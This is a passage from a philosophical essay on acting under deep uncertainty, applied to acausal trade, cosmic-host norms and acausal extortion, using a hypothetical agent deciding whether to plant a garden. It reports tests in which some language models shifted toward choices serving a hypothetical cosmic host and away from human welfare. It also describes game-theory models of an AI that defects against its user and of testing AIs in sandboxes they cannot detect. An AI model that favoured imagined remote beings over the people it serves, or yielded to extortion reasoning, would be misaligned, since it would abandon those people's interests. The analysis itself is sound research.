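Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, in which people base decisions on the effects they are not clueless about. Their main example, from Mogensen, compares a donation for malaria nets with one that grants a wish to a sick child. In their simplified version, the nets bring 10 units of benefit to one child and the wish brings 1 unit to another. The nets may also help or harm future generations by a much larger amount. Once the future is included, the expected value of the nets ranges from −60 to 15, while that of the wish is 6, so maximality permits either. Someone who uses bracketing sets the future aside and chooses the nets.

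For TOM, bracketing seems to favor leaving the plot bare, because the cost of the garden is clear and the effects of remote beings are not. In *Bracketing cluelessness*, a less formal account with the same title, Clifton (2025) suggests that bracketing could justify ignoring acausal influence on distant parts of the cosmos. That would give people a reason to ignore it other than that it sounds absurd.

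But the result depends on how TOM divides up the effects. Kollin and colleagues look for the largest groups of people or places for which one act is clearly better. Suppose TOM considers three groups: itself on Earth, any copies that the demander runs, and any copies that the opponent runs. Planting is clearly better for TOM and the demander's copies together, with a net value between 490 and 1,990, but clearly worse for TOM and the opponent's copies together, with a net value between −2,010 and −510. Adding the missing group to either pair makes it unclear which act is better. These pairs are therefore the largest clear groups, and because they favour opposite acts, bracketing gives no answer.

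If TOM divides the effects by place instead, and any remote place might contain either being, only the effect on Earth is clear, so TOM should leave the plot bare. This recommendation depends entirely on dividing by place rather than by person. Clifton thinks that dividing by place is much more likely to give people guidance, but admits that places do not seem to matter morally.

A simpler version of bracketing ignores each individual for whom the better act is unclear, then adds up the rest. It can recommend an act that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose one act gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Bob or Carol, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. The other act gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Carol would have missed out. The second act always produces the larger total, 20 units rather than 11. But it is unclear which act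 is better for Bob or for Carol, so the simpler version counts only Ann's 1 unit and recommends the first act. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) still defends this version. Kollin and colleagues prefer to look for the largest groups for which one act is clearly better overall. This avoids the problem because the second act is clearly better for all three people taken together.

Both versions can rank three acts in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues show how to stop an agent with such a ranking from making a series of trades that leaves it worse off, but they do not fully explain when it should gather more information. This gap matters less for TOM, because no information about EGBERT will ever arrive.

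### Possibilities that are not on the list

So far, TOM has been able to name the beings that might respond to the garden. DiGiovanni, one of the inventors of bracketing, uses the term "unawareness" for a deeper ignorance, in which people cannot even conceive of many of the possibilities that matter. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone cannot compare the overall expected value of their options once they account for their unawareness.

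TOM could add one more entry to its sum for all the beings it has not thought of. Suppose this entry could be worth anything from −5,000 to 5,000. Even if TOM then learned the exact probabilities of the demander and the opponent, and they gave planting a net value of 90, the full sum could still be anywhere from −4,910 to 5,090.

The natural reply is that TOM knows nothing about the missing beings, so they are as likely to favour the garden as to oppose it, and the entry should be zero. In a 2026 forum post, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which side the missing possibilities favour does not make them symmetric, because discovering a new one should change people's view of those they still haven't discovered.

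That answer is too quick. Someone who gives heads a probability of one half before a coin toss will change it after seeing the coin, but this does not show that one half was wrong. The objection is stronger if TOM has reason to think its list is already lopsided. For instance, someone who starts from a frightening story about a being that punishes refusal will probably think of similar beings more easily than of beings that would object to compliance, so the list would leave out more of the beings that object. This counts against planting, but TOM cannot say by how much.

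### Ignoring very small probabilities

TOM might avoid all these difficulties by treating any sufficiently small probability as zero. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in ten thousand, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day. By that standard TOM can ignore both the demander and the opponent. That leaves only the cost of the garden, so raising the stakes can't change the answer.

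Any particular cut-off is hard to justify. If TOM ignored probabilities below one in a million, its range of 0.5 to 2 in a million would straddle the cut-off, so TOM could not tell whether the rule applied.

The rule also depends on how people group the possibilities. Many beings that are each negligible can make the same demand, so TOM should apply the cut-off to demands rather than to individual beings. But, as with the principle of indifference, TOM can always divide a demand further, until each part falls below the cut-off.

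Small risks can also add up. If ten million drivers each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody and skip the precaution that would prevent it, about ten people will die. Even if the precaution had no downside, a driver who treated the risk as zero would have no reason to take it. A defender of the rule could use tiny probabilities to break ties, or could apply the cut-off to a whole series of choices, but the second option requires deciding which choices belong to the same series.

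Kollin and colleagues note that ignoring small probabilities would not solve the general problem of cluelessness, because people can also be clueless about likely effects, such as population growth. The rule does give TOM a clear answer, but only because TOM has chosen a cut-off high enough to produce it.

### Falling back on common sense

In the LessWrong discussion of acausal extortion, one participant suggested that it can be rational to rely on common sense when an abstract argument seems compelling but is hard to evaluate. Anxiety about an imagined future can make a weak argument seem strong. This argument concerns how far people should trust their own reasoning and doesn't depend on which beings exist.

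Discounting a doubtful argument is not enough. Suppose TOM has convinced itself that the demander is as likely as possible and the opponent as unlikely as possible, so that planting is worth 1,500 − 10 = 1,490. If such arguments are sound one time in a thousand and otherwise irrelevant, planting is worth 0.001 × 1,500 − 10 = −8.5, and TOM should not plant. But larger stakes can outweigh the doubt, as with Pascal's mugger. If the 1,500 were a thousand times larger and the 10 stayed the same, planting would again be worth 1,490.

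The appeal to common sense is stronger if bad reasoning can also point in the wrong direction. If TOM is no better than chance at picking the likelier being, the demands cancel on average, however large the stakes. Planting would be worthwhile if TOM did even slightly better than chance, but nobody has ever been able to check a prediction about a being like EGBERT, so TOM has no record of success or failure to show whether it does. Someone who distrusts exact probabilities could also object that "no better than chance" is itself an exact probability.

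The worried participant in the discussion raised a different objection, that relying on common sense amounts to claiming an intuition is more likely to be right because more people share it. Majorities have often been wrong, especially about things humans did not evolve to deal with, such as a superintelligence.

This is a fair objection to anyone who treats common sense as a source of knowledge about superintelligences. But if people's intuitions about such minds are unreliable, so is the intuition that one of them wants a particular thing and will punish anyone who refuses. A person can decline to act on that intuition without having a better theory of what remote beings want.

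People already make many decisions without knowing how to weigh the reasons. Greaves points out that choosing a degree, taking a job or deciding whether to have children can also involve complex cluelessness, and that most people learn to accept some arbitrariness in such choices. But someone choosing between two jobs usually knows something good about each, whereas TOM knows only that the garden would cost 10.

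## Can an agent deal with all the possible beings at once?

A garden on the plot would please one possible being and offend another, so TOM has to choose between them. Some people who write about acausal trade suggest that an agent could avoid this choice by doing a small favour for every being that might exist, in proportion to its probability, or by doing things that most of those beings would want. The agent would need to know roughly what the whole population of remote beings is like, but not which of them are real. This approach suits trades better than threats, since nobody gains by looking for more threateners.

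### Armstrong's rooms

Stuart Armstrong published a simple model of this kind of trade in 2017. There are *N* rooms, and the agent in room *i* exists with probability *p*ᵢ. Each agent has its own utility function and can act only in its own room. The agents never meet or communicate, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. An agent can still give up some of its own utility to raise another's if it expects the other to do the same.

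Armstrong's example has two rooms, and we can suppose TOM is in one of them. TOM can raise the other agent's utility by giving up some of its own. It gives up little at first, but each further increase takes more, so that raising the other's utility by *x* lowers TOM's by *x*²/2 in total. The same is true for the other agent. If both certainly exist and each raises the other's utility by *x*, each has a net gain of *x* − *x*²/2. This is largest when *x* is 1, where each receives 1 and gives up 1/2, for a net gain of 1/2.

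Now suppose each gives the other only a probability *q* of existing. The expected gain is

*q* × *x* − *x*²/2,

which is largest when *x* = *q* and then comes to *q*²/2. If *q* is 0.5, the gain is 0.125, a quarter of what it was under certainty. If *q* is 0.1, the gain is 0.005, a hundredth of what it was. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". The partner is less likely to exist, and if it does exist it gives less, because it has the same doubts about TOM.

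The effect is severe when there are many candidates. Suppose exactly one of a million possible partners exists, all are equally likely, and each wants something different. If they are as doubtful about TOM as TOM is about them, TOM should give each a millionth of a unit. Its total expected gain is then

10^6 × (10^−6)²/2 = 5 × 10^−7,

or a millionth of what it would gain from one partner that certainly existed. Armstrong thinks a huge number of rooms might make up for this. To get back to a gain of 1/2, TOM would need a trillion possible partners, each with a one-in-a-million chance of existing, so that a million of them existed on average.

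It would help much more if all million candidates wanted the same thing, because a single gift would then serve whichever of them was real. TOM would in effect have one partner that certainly existed. If that partner was equally sure of what TOM wanted, the gain would again be 1/2.

The model takes the probabilities as given, but Armstrong warns that they may be very hard to find. A remote agent knows nothing about TOM beyond a statistical picture of how universes begin and how often life evolves in them. If TOM is an unusual sort of mind, the remote agent will not expect it, and TOM cannot tell the agent that it exists. TOM's existence is some evidence that minds like it are common, but only minds like TOM have this evidence.

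An unusual agent is therefore less likely to benefit from acausal trade and has less reason to take part. Armstrong imagines a community of people with the same goals, one of whom is put in charge and reasons differently from the rest. No remote agent could have foreseen this, so that person can stop cooperating without affecting how anyone elsewhere treats the community. If all agents are unusual and want different things, it is almost impossible to work out which of them exist, and there may be no trade.

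### Cooperation among agents who reason alike

A second approach, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs less information about the other agents. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in 2017. It extends the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, in which each twin's choice is evidence of what the other will choose. In a large enough universe, some distant agents probably reason much as people on Earth do. Some of them will have different values and care what happens outside their own surroundings. If a person takes their values into account, that is evidence that they take hers into account too, and everyone may end up better off.

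*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) presents a mathematical version of this idea. This kind of cooperation relies on similarity between agents, whereas other forms of acausal trade rely on agents simulating each other. Treutlein therefore thinks humans might be able to cooperate in this way, while trade by simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI. The model sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances, so TOM only needs to estimate what share of the agents who reason as it does belong to each type, without identifying any individual.

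As a starting point for that estimate, Oesterheld looked at the values of people who find this kind of reasoning persuasive, and at what biological and cultural evolution tend to make creatures value. TOM's own values are also a sample, but of only one agent.

With a single partner, the condition for cooperating is simple. Let *c* be what cooperating costs TOM, and *b* what TOM gains if the partner cooperates. Let *r* be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate if TOM does than if TOM doesn't. On an evidential view, TOM should cooperate if

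*r* × *b* > *c*.

If the cost is 10 and the benefit 100, a correlation of 0.05 is too weak because the expected benefit is only 5. A correlation of 0.2 is enough because the expected benefit is 20. A causal decision theorist would ignore the correlation.

In Treutlein's model, a large universe can add losses as well as benefits when TOM cooperates. With a thousand such partners, even a correlation of 0.05 brings an expected benefit of 5,000, so the condition seems very easy to meet if the only loss is the 10 that TOM gives up. But a universe with room for a thousand partners probably also contains many agents who share TOM's values, and if TOM cooperates, they probably do too. TOM has to count their sacrifices as losses, because no remote agent could do it a favour unless it cared about what happens elsewhere.

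Suppose 60 per cent of the agents share TOM's values and reason exactly as it does, while 40 per cent have other values. Each like-minded agent that cooperates loses 1 unit by TOM's standards. Each of the others adds 3 units if it cooperates. If a fraction *s* of the others reason closely enough to TOM to cooperate when it does, cooperating pays only if

0.4 × *s* × 3 > 0.6 × 1,

so *s* has to be more than 0.5. Multiplying the number of agents by a million multiplies both sides equally. The size of the universe makes it likelier that suitable partners exist, but once there are many agents of every type, only their proportions matter.

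Treutlein also finds Armstrong's double decrease in an example with two types, where each type divides its resources between its own values and the other's. How steeply the gains fall depends on how quickly extra resources lose value. The table shows the gains that Treutlein's formulas imply, compared with what each type could expect if everyone served only their own values. The logarithmic case assumes a billion units of resources.

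| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Gain if utility is the square root of resources | Gain if utility is the logarithm of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

With logarithmic utility, a small share of one agent's resources can give another agent most of what it wants, so trade remains worthwhile under much more doubt. Even then, if the other type's probability is below one in a billion, it isn't worth using any resources on that type.

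These results assume that each type has many agents. Treutlein says it is unclear what happens if there are as many types as agents, in which case each agent might have few partners or none. This is close to Armstrong's worry that everyone might be unusual. The model also assumes that all agents have a common prior, and relaxing that assumption could reduce the gains further or make the analysis fail. TOM and a remote being would not have a common prior if they used different programming languages to measure simplicity.

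The agents must also settle on the same compromise. Treutlein proves that to avoid waste, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. They could choose the weights using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have had without a deal. Treutlein suggests this solution might serve as a focal point because it follows from a few plausible axioms. A remote being could work out those axioms without knowing anything about human culture, which makes the solution a better candidate than fame. But the result depends on what the parties would have done without a deal, and Treutlein leaves open how to decide that when nobody has bargained.

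Similarity doesn't remove the need for a model either. Distant agents won't be exact copies of TOM, so TOM has to work out what a somewhat different mind in a somewhat different situation would do if TOM cooperated, while that mind tries to work out the same thing about TOM. Treutlein concludes that there is no principled distinction between evidential cooperation and acausal trade. TOM still needs a rough model of a whole class of beings, though not a detailed model of any one of them.

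### Norms instead of deals

If wishes that many beings share matter more than peculiar ones, it makes sense to look for the most widely shared. Andrew Critch does this in *acausal normalcy*, the LessWrong post that recommends proofs over simulations. The post begins with the familiar story of a human and an alien civilisation that simulate each other and reach a deal, such as some beautiful paperclips in return for happy lives for some animals.

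Critch thinks such one-to-one deals are inefficient. A civilisation would do better to work out what remote civilisations in general would value, so that many of them might reward it at once. The civilisation could also help settle which norms they all follow, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch's main example is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Very different beings seem more likely to favour a norm like "get my consent before entering my home" than a rule about following each season's fashions.

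Reasoning about norms can seem circular, since each civilisation supports a norm partly because it expects others to support it. Critch argues that a short proof can break the circle. Computer scientists had already studied this problem with programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove suitable facts about each other. The programs can cooperate even if their code differs, and they never cooperate with a program that defects.

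Proofs of this kind usually rely on Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. James Payor found a shorter route, which Critch extended to groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. As *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it, a group is "trustworthy" in a special sense if a proof that everyone in it will cooperate guarantees that everyone will. Payor's lemma assumes that the members can prove one thing about themselves, that they will all cooperate if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy. From this it follows in six steps that they do cooperate:

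1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because a proof of cooperation could not then turn out to be wrong.
2. So if there is a proof that the group cooperates, there is also a proof that it is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, it cooperates.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, if there is a proof that the group cooperates, it cooperates. In other words, the group is trustworthy.
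5. Steps 1 to 4 are themselves a proof that the group is trustworthy.
6. By step 3, the group cooperates.

No agent has to simulate another. Payor described the underlying idea as thinking about the other party's reasoning, but assuming that whenever they check whether you will cooperate, the answer is yes. According to Critch, the six-step proof takes about a third as much logic as one that first proves Löb's theorem.

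The lemma solves the problem of regress, but it applies only if the third step is true of the group's actual members. Programs that can read one another's code can check this. TOM's main difficulty is being unable to check whether EGBERT is disposed to cooperate with trustworthy groups. The lemma also covers only agents who are certain of one another. *Payor's Lemma*, a LessWrong reference page, describes a version for agents who are unsure of one another as a possibility that may not work out.

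TOM might try to get around this by defining the group as all the beings that satisfy the assumption. The lemma would then guarantee that they all cooperate, but not that the group has any members besides TOM. It also wouldn't define what cooperating consists of. The rules of a prisoner's dilemma specify which move is cooperative, but TOM has no comparable rule for deciding whether cooperating means planting the plot or leaving it bare.

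The case for boundaries therefore depends on how common the norm is among remote beings, and there is little evidence about this. Membranes, fences and firewalls are varied, but they all come from one planet, and their makers have a common ancestor. Critch's argument for thinking they are more than a local accident is that boundaries seem fundamental to the existence of any beings that could have norms. That is a better reason to expect a wish to be widespread than any TOM has for gardens. Critch does not think the norms are irresistible, and expects them to give civilisations time to reflect and to reject what they don't endorse.

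### The cosmic host

Nick Bostrom reaches a similar idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) by asking who else might exist. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever entity or set of entities has preferences that dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation that contains us, or gods. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists because this could be true in several independent ways. For example, the universe may be vast or infinite, or there may be many universes.

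The members of the host might share norms, either because similar pressures gave them similar preferences or because they coordinate by modelling one another's choices. Bostrom argues that people would then have prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms, much as someone sharing a sleeping compartment has a reason to leave the window open if all the other passengers want it open. One moral reason is humility, since humans are unlikely to be better judges of morality than a typical member of the host.

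Humility is hard to practise without knowing what the others think. Bostrom acknowledges that without a message from the host, it may seem that we can learn its moral views only by thinking about morality ourselves. He suggests imagining how a disinterested observer, or one with a different evolutionary past, would see things. This can correct some obvious biases, but a human is still imagining the observer.

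A 2026 LessWrong post on whether anyone could discover the norms breaks Bostrom's argument into five assumptions, each depending on the ones before it. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, at least some must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Some of those preferences must be binding on us, or at least prudent for us to follow, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If TOM gave each assumption a probability of 0.8, supposing the earlier ones held, the probability of all five would be 0.8^5, or about 0.33. At 0.5 each, it would be about 0.03.

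The post gives reasons to doubt even the lower rungs. Octopuses are clever and have dexterous limbs, but they haven't built radio telescopes, so intelligence need not lead to technology or to thinking about distant strangers. Advanced civilisations might also hide, lie dormant for billions of years, or take no interest in what happens elsewhere. The post suggests that people may be unable to establish whether the host exists through reasoning and simulation, just as TOM could not learn whether B was real by running B's program. They would then need evidence from astronomy.

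A follow-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, reports some early tests on language models. The models read 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, and chose between options that favoured human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the preferences of the cosmic host. In some tests they first read a "constitution", a statement of principles that assumed 90 per cent confidence in the host's existence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the option favouring the host 18 per cent of the time without a constitution and 35 per cent with one. A version that contained only the principles of decision theory, with no mention of the cosmos, had a larger effect, adding 25 percentage points instead of 17.

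Other models varied widely. With the full constitution, Gemini 3 Flash moved even further towards the host than Gemini 3 Pro, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 hardly moved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the host's side 10 percentage points more often. Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, but most of that shift went to reducing suffering and only 4 points went to the host. Google has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which moved less with the full constitution but about as much with the one based on decision theory. Most results came from only three runs, and it is unclear how much the models were reasoning and how much they were matching patterns in the text. The experiment also could not test whether the norms are discoverable, because language models wrote the scenarios and the options. A model that chose the option representing the host's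 wishes was agreeing with a language model's guess about them.

### Which population counts?

Dealing with everyone at once still leaves a selection problem. TOM has to choose a population instead of a single being, and decide how much each member counts. Bostrom lists several ways of dividing influence over cosmic norms, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations.

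The choice of weighting scheme can easily reverse the answer. Suppose three civilisations have an opinion about TOM's plot. The first has a billion members, uses 90 per cent of the energy and wants a garden. The other two each have two billion members, use 5 per cent of the energy and want the plot bare. Leaving it bare wins by two to one if each civilisation gets one vote, and by four to one if each person does. The garden wins by nine to one if votes are weighted by energy use. Bostrom warns against insisting on whichever scheme seems fairest to us, because the cosmic order might use another. The advice is reasonable, but TOM cannot find out which scheme is in use.

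In evidential cooperation, correlation is supposed to determine the population, which consists of the agents whose choices correlate with TOM's. But correlation comes in degrees, and agents might cooperate with only some of those who qualify. Treutlein gives an example with three players who would get 3 units each by serving only their own values. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the first two would do better to cooperate only with each other, which gets them 5 each, because the third benefits a great deal from their help and has little to offer in return.

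Another of Treutlein's examples has no stable arrangement that leaves everyone at least as well off as acting alone. When each player acts alone, the first two get 5 each and the third gets 15. If the first two pursue a shared goal, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each and the third 15, so somebody always has a reason to reject the deal. TOM therefore has to know which group the others have decided to cooperate with before it can do its share for "everyone".

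TOM or humanity could easily be the player they leave out. A civilisation confined to one planet has little to offer beings that control galaxies. Its members may also reason too differently from most remote agents for their choices to be evidence of what those agents will choose. Bostrom describes humans as approaching the host to join it, rather than as members with a vote.

Humans might also be a poor guide to what the host wants. Bostrom calls it very shaky to infer the host's values from those of humans or the AIs they are likely to build. These values could be a fair sample if most of the host's members were superintelligences built by humanlike civilisations, but the host might include supernatural beings, or minds with origins nothing like ours. Even a perfect sample could mislead, because an agent can share a being's values without serving them. If every superintelligence wants a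 high reward for itself, building another that wants the same does nothing for the others.

TOM could look for acts that have good results whichever population it counts. If beings of every kind would want visitors to ask before entering someone's home, TOM doesn't need to know how the votes are divided. This is the most promising version of the proposal, and it explains why Critch expects acausal norms to look so ordinary. But TOM is likely to have reason already to choose an act on which nearly all populations agree, and that agreement doesn't help it decide matters on which they differ. For example, TOM needs nobody's consent to plant a garden on its own empty plot or to leave the ground bare, so a norm about boundaries doesn't favour either choice.

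## Does not knowing what is demanded remove the point of a threat?

EGBERT may want a garden on TOM's plot, but it gains from a threat only if the threat makes TOM more likely to plant one. That is hard if TOM has no idea that EGBERT wants a garden. Punishing a copy of TOM also takes resources that EGBERT could use for its other goals. TOM's ignorance might therefore protect TOM by making threats a waste of effort.

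### When a threat pays

Let *G* be what the threatener gains if the target complies, and *C* what it costs to follow through. Let *r* be the rise in the chance of compliance that comes from the threatener's being disposed to punish. The threat pays only if

*r* × *G* > *C*.

Strictly, the threatener has to punish only the targets that refuse. But if only one target in a hundred complies, it still has to punish the other 99, so the simple condition is close enough.

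Suppose EGBERT gains 10^6 if TOM obeys and loses 10^3 by making the copies. The threat is then worthwhile only if it raises the probability that TOM obeys by more than 0.001. If TOM takes 10,000 possible threateners equally seriously, they all want different things, and TOM picks one at random to obey, each threat raises that probability by about 0.0001. The expected gain is about 100 and the loss is 1,000, so a being that cared about results would not make the threat. EGBERT also doesn't know whether TOM exists. If it thinks the chance is 1%, the expected gain falls to about 1, while the loss is still 1,000.

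A threat could still be worth making if the figures were different. If following through meant a loss of only 10, a gain of 100 would justify it, and a being with enormous resources might lose that little by punishing. Dividing TOM's attention among more rivals reduces the gain but does not make it zero.

Beings that want the same thing still face this problem. If 2,000 of the 10,000 want a garden, TOM will plant one with a probability of 0.2. If one of the 2,000 dropped its threat, the probability would still be 1,999/9,999, or about 0.1999. Each of them gets nearly the whole benefit from the others' threats, so it would do best to leave the punishing to them.

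### How accurate do the models have to be?

People often dismiss acausal threats on the ground that nobody could predict a remote mind accurately. Newcomb's problem shows that a predictor does not always need to be very accurate. If it is right with probability *a*, an evidential decision theorist takes one box when

*a* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which is true once *a* passes 50.05 per cent. The threshold is so low because the possible prize is a thousand times the sum that the agent gives up. It would be just as low for a threat whose penalty was a thousand times worse than complying, if the threatener misjudged compliers and refusers equally often.

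The agent must still know what the predictor rewards. Let *w* be the probability that it rewards taking one box, with the remaining probability on its rewarding the opposite. The condition becomes

(2*w* − 1) × (2*a* − 1) > 0.001.

If *w* is exactly one half, the left side is zero, as in the earlier case of two opposed predictors. But at these stakes, a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate regains its influence once *w* exceeds about 50.051 per cent.

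If TOM thinks one demand is more likely than another, this helps a threatener only if TOM favours what that threatener wants. Suppose half the possible EGBERTs want a garden and half want a bare plot, and TOM would choose either with equal probability if nobody threatened it. Thinking about threats makes TOM 60 per cent likely to plant a garden. The EGBERTs that want a garden are now 10 percentage points more likely to get their way, and the others are 10 points less likely. On average, threats have not changed how often an EGBERT gets its way. They would change it only if TOM's guesses were correlated with what the actual being wants.

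### Why bluffing is better for the threatener

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky set out several obstacles to Roko's argument. The most obvious is that punishing people for the past gains nothing, an objection other users had raised in 2010. Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter. Many theorists deny that rational agents must always defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and most of their arguments also cast doubt on the claim that a rational agent would never carry out an old threat.

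The more serious obstacle is that a target must know a great deal about the threatener to rule out a bluff. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, expecting cooperation in return. For a threatener, the equivalent of defecting is to be believed but never punish anyone. Yudkowsky allowed that two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might rule out defection if both badly wanted to cooperate. But a target has no reason to work hard to give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats. Yudkowsky said there were further obstacles but chose not to discuss them.

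This affects how to measure *r*. Suppose one in a hundred people who hear of a threat complies out of fear, and would be just as afraid if the being were bluffing. The chance of compliance is then 0.01 whether or not the being would follow through, so *r* is zero. The being might benefit from this fear, but the fear gives it no reason to punish anyone.

A commenter on the same post asked why a slight increase in compliance wouldn't be enough to make the threat worthwhile. It would be, if the increase came from the being's actual willingness to punish. If 1.2 per cent of targets complied with beings that follow through and 1 per cent complied with bluffers, the increase would be 0.002, which would make the threat worthwhile under the earlier figures. But targets would have to be able to tell the two kinds of being apart.

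According to *Roko's basilisk*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, some decision procedures would allow an agent to follow through on acausal threats, by the same methods that allow cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. However, agents using those procedures would not necessarily give in to blackmail. Following through against such an agent would also require a large amount of shared information and trust.

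### Is it enough to model the relevant part?

A forum post from April 2026 disputes the need for detailed knowledge. It argues that whether a superintelligence would punish people depends on a short piece of reasoning about whether punishment is worthwhile, and that most of its mind is irrelevant to the question. On this view, a human can follow the same reasoning, so the two would be like calculators working on the same sum.

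A model can leave out a great deal and still be useful, as the models people use to predict the chess program Stockfish do. But those people know that Stockfish's calculations determine its moves. Someone who models only a fragment of a remote mind has to know that this fragment controls what the mind does, and that requires knowing something about the rest of the mind.

The author considers a version of this problem in which the being works through the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the conclusion. The author replies that if the being can rationally ignore the reasoning, the human was wrong to think it sound. That is true, but the human still needs to know whether the being can ignore it.

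Two beings might be alike except that one carries out its threats and the other bluffs. If a person's sketch of them is too rough to distinguish them, the person will comply equally often with both, so neither gains by punishing. To distinguish them, the sketch would have to include whatever makes them differ. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* contrasts vaguely imagining a future AI with simulating one in enough detail to make a specific, conditional deal. Its author thinks such a simulation would take something like a planet-sized brain.

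The 2026 post also suggests that a being could save resources by punishing in only a small, random share of cases. That would lower *C*, but punishment would still not be worthwhile if *r* is zero. Even a perfect model of how a being reasons about punishment would not show what it wants TOM to do with the plot.

### Games in which one player can simulate another

Simulation can give one agent leverage over another if they know enough about each other. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to find out exactly what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she expects the AI to defect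 and leaves her money in the bank.

Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI's code in a sandbox first, and the AI either cannot tell that it is in a simulation or cannot act on that knowledge. There is now an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone, in which the company makes the AI defect 7 per cent of the time. Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating it. Simulating saves her an expected 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, which equals its cost. The company earns an average of $25,000 whether its AI cooperates or defects, because a defecting AI earns it $150,000 one time in six. Alice gains $16,250 on average.

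Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation makes such improvements possible in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, provided it uses few enough resources. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. In one of their examples, two people set up a profitable business and one of them protects the proceeds with a password. If the other could discover the password through simulation, the person choosing it would refuse to go into business.

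The Threat Game has one stable outcome in which the threatener gets its way and another in which the target would refuse, so the threatener leaves it alone. If one player always simulates the other and then makes the best reply, the only stable outcome left is the one that favours the player being simulated. Simulating the other player is therefore a disadvantage in this and similar games. A threatener that simulates its target will find that the target would refuse, and give up, while a target that simulates its threatener will find that the threatener is determined, and give in.

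The results rest on strong assumptions. The players know the game and its payoffs, only one of them can simulate the other, and the simulation is perfectly reliable. The simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns, so it never carries out a threat that no longer serves its interests. Alice must also be sure that the code she tests is the code she will deal with.

The outcome can change if the simulation reveals slightly less. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider a simulator that learns only how likely each action is. In their version, Alice gains $20,000 if a robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. The robot's owner can make it cooperate only slightly more than five times in six. Alice would still trust it after simulating it, but at exactly five in six her expected gain is

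5/6 × $20,000 − 1/6 × $100,000 = 0,

so she never recovers what the simulation cost. She stops simulating, and without simulation she walks away. They prove that this kind of simulation cannot help in any game where the robot sees what Alice has done before it acts. It can help if, for example, Alice has the option of trusting the robot only partly.

### Simulations inside simulations

TOM's situation is more like a game in which the players don't know whether they are simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two AIs in a prisoner's dilemma with a device that has both their programs. Before they choose, the device shows them a simulation of themselves in the same situation. A single simulation would not help, because anyone who had watched one would know they were real and could safely defect. The simulated AIs therefore have a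 device too, which shows them a further simulation, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, such as 1 per cent, that the device does not run a simulation and the AIs must choose immediately.

However many simulations an AI has watched, it now has only a 1 per cent chance of being the real one. Suppose both AIs cooperate unless they have seen a defection, and the payoffs are the same as for the psychological twins: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. An AI that defects has a 1 per cent chance of gaining an extra $1,000, so its expected gain is $10. But it has a 99 per cent chance of being a simulation, in which case the real pair will see the defection and get $1,000 each instead of $1,000,000. That makes the expected loss about $989,000, so the AI cooperates.

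Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and reality to the last. Like other repeated games, the game can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including unfair ones. For example, one AI could insist that the other accept a bad deal whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and punish any refusal by defecting.

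They still expect the device to be used mainly when everyone benefits, because each player must agree to act through a program that the device can run. TOM never agreed to this, and no device holds both its program and EGBERT's. If someone built one, TOM and EGBERT would know who their opponent was and what game they were playing.

The AIs in this game care only about what happens in the real world. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with a puzzle Elga published in 2004, in which Dr. Evil learns that copies of him will suffer unless they surrender. This threat does not influence someone who cares only about the real world, even if that person is a copy. TOM's fear of EGBERT also depends on TOM caring what happens to itself if it is a simulation.

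### Would someone punish TOM whatever it did?

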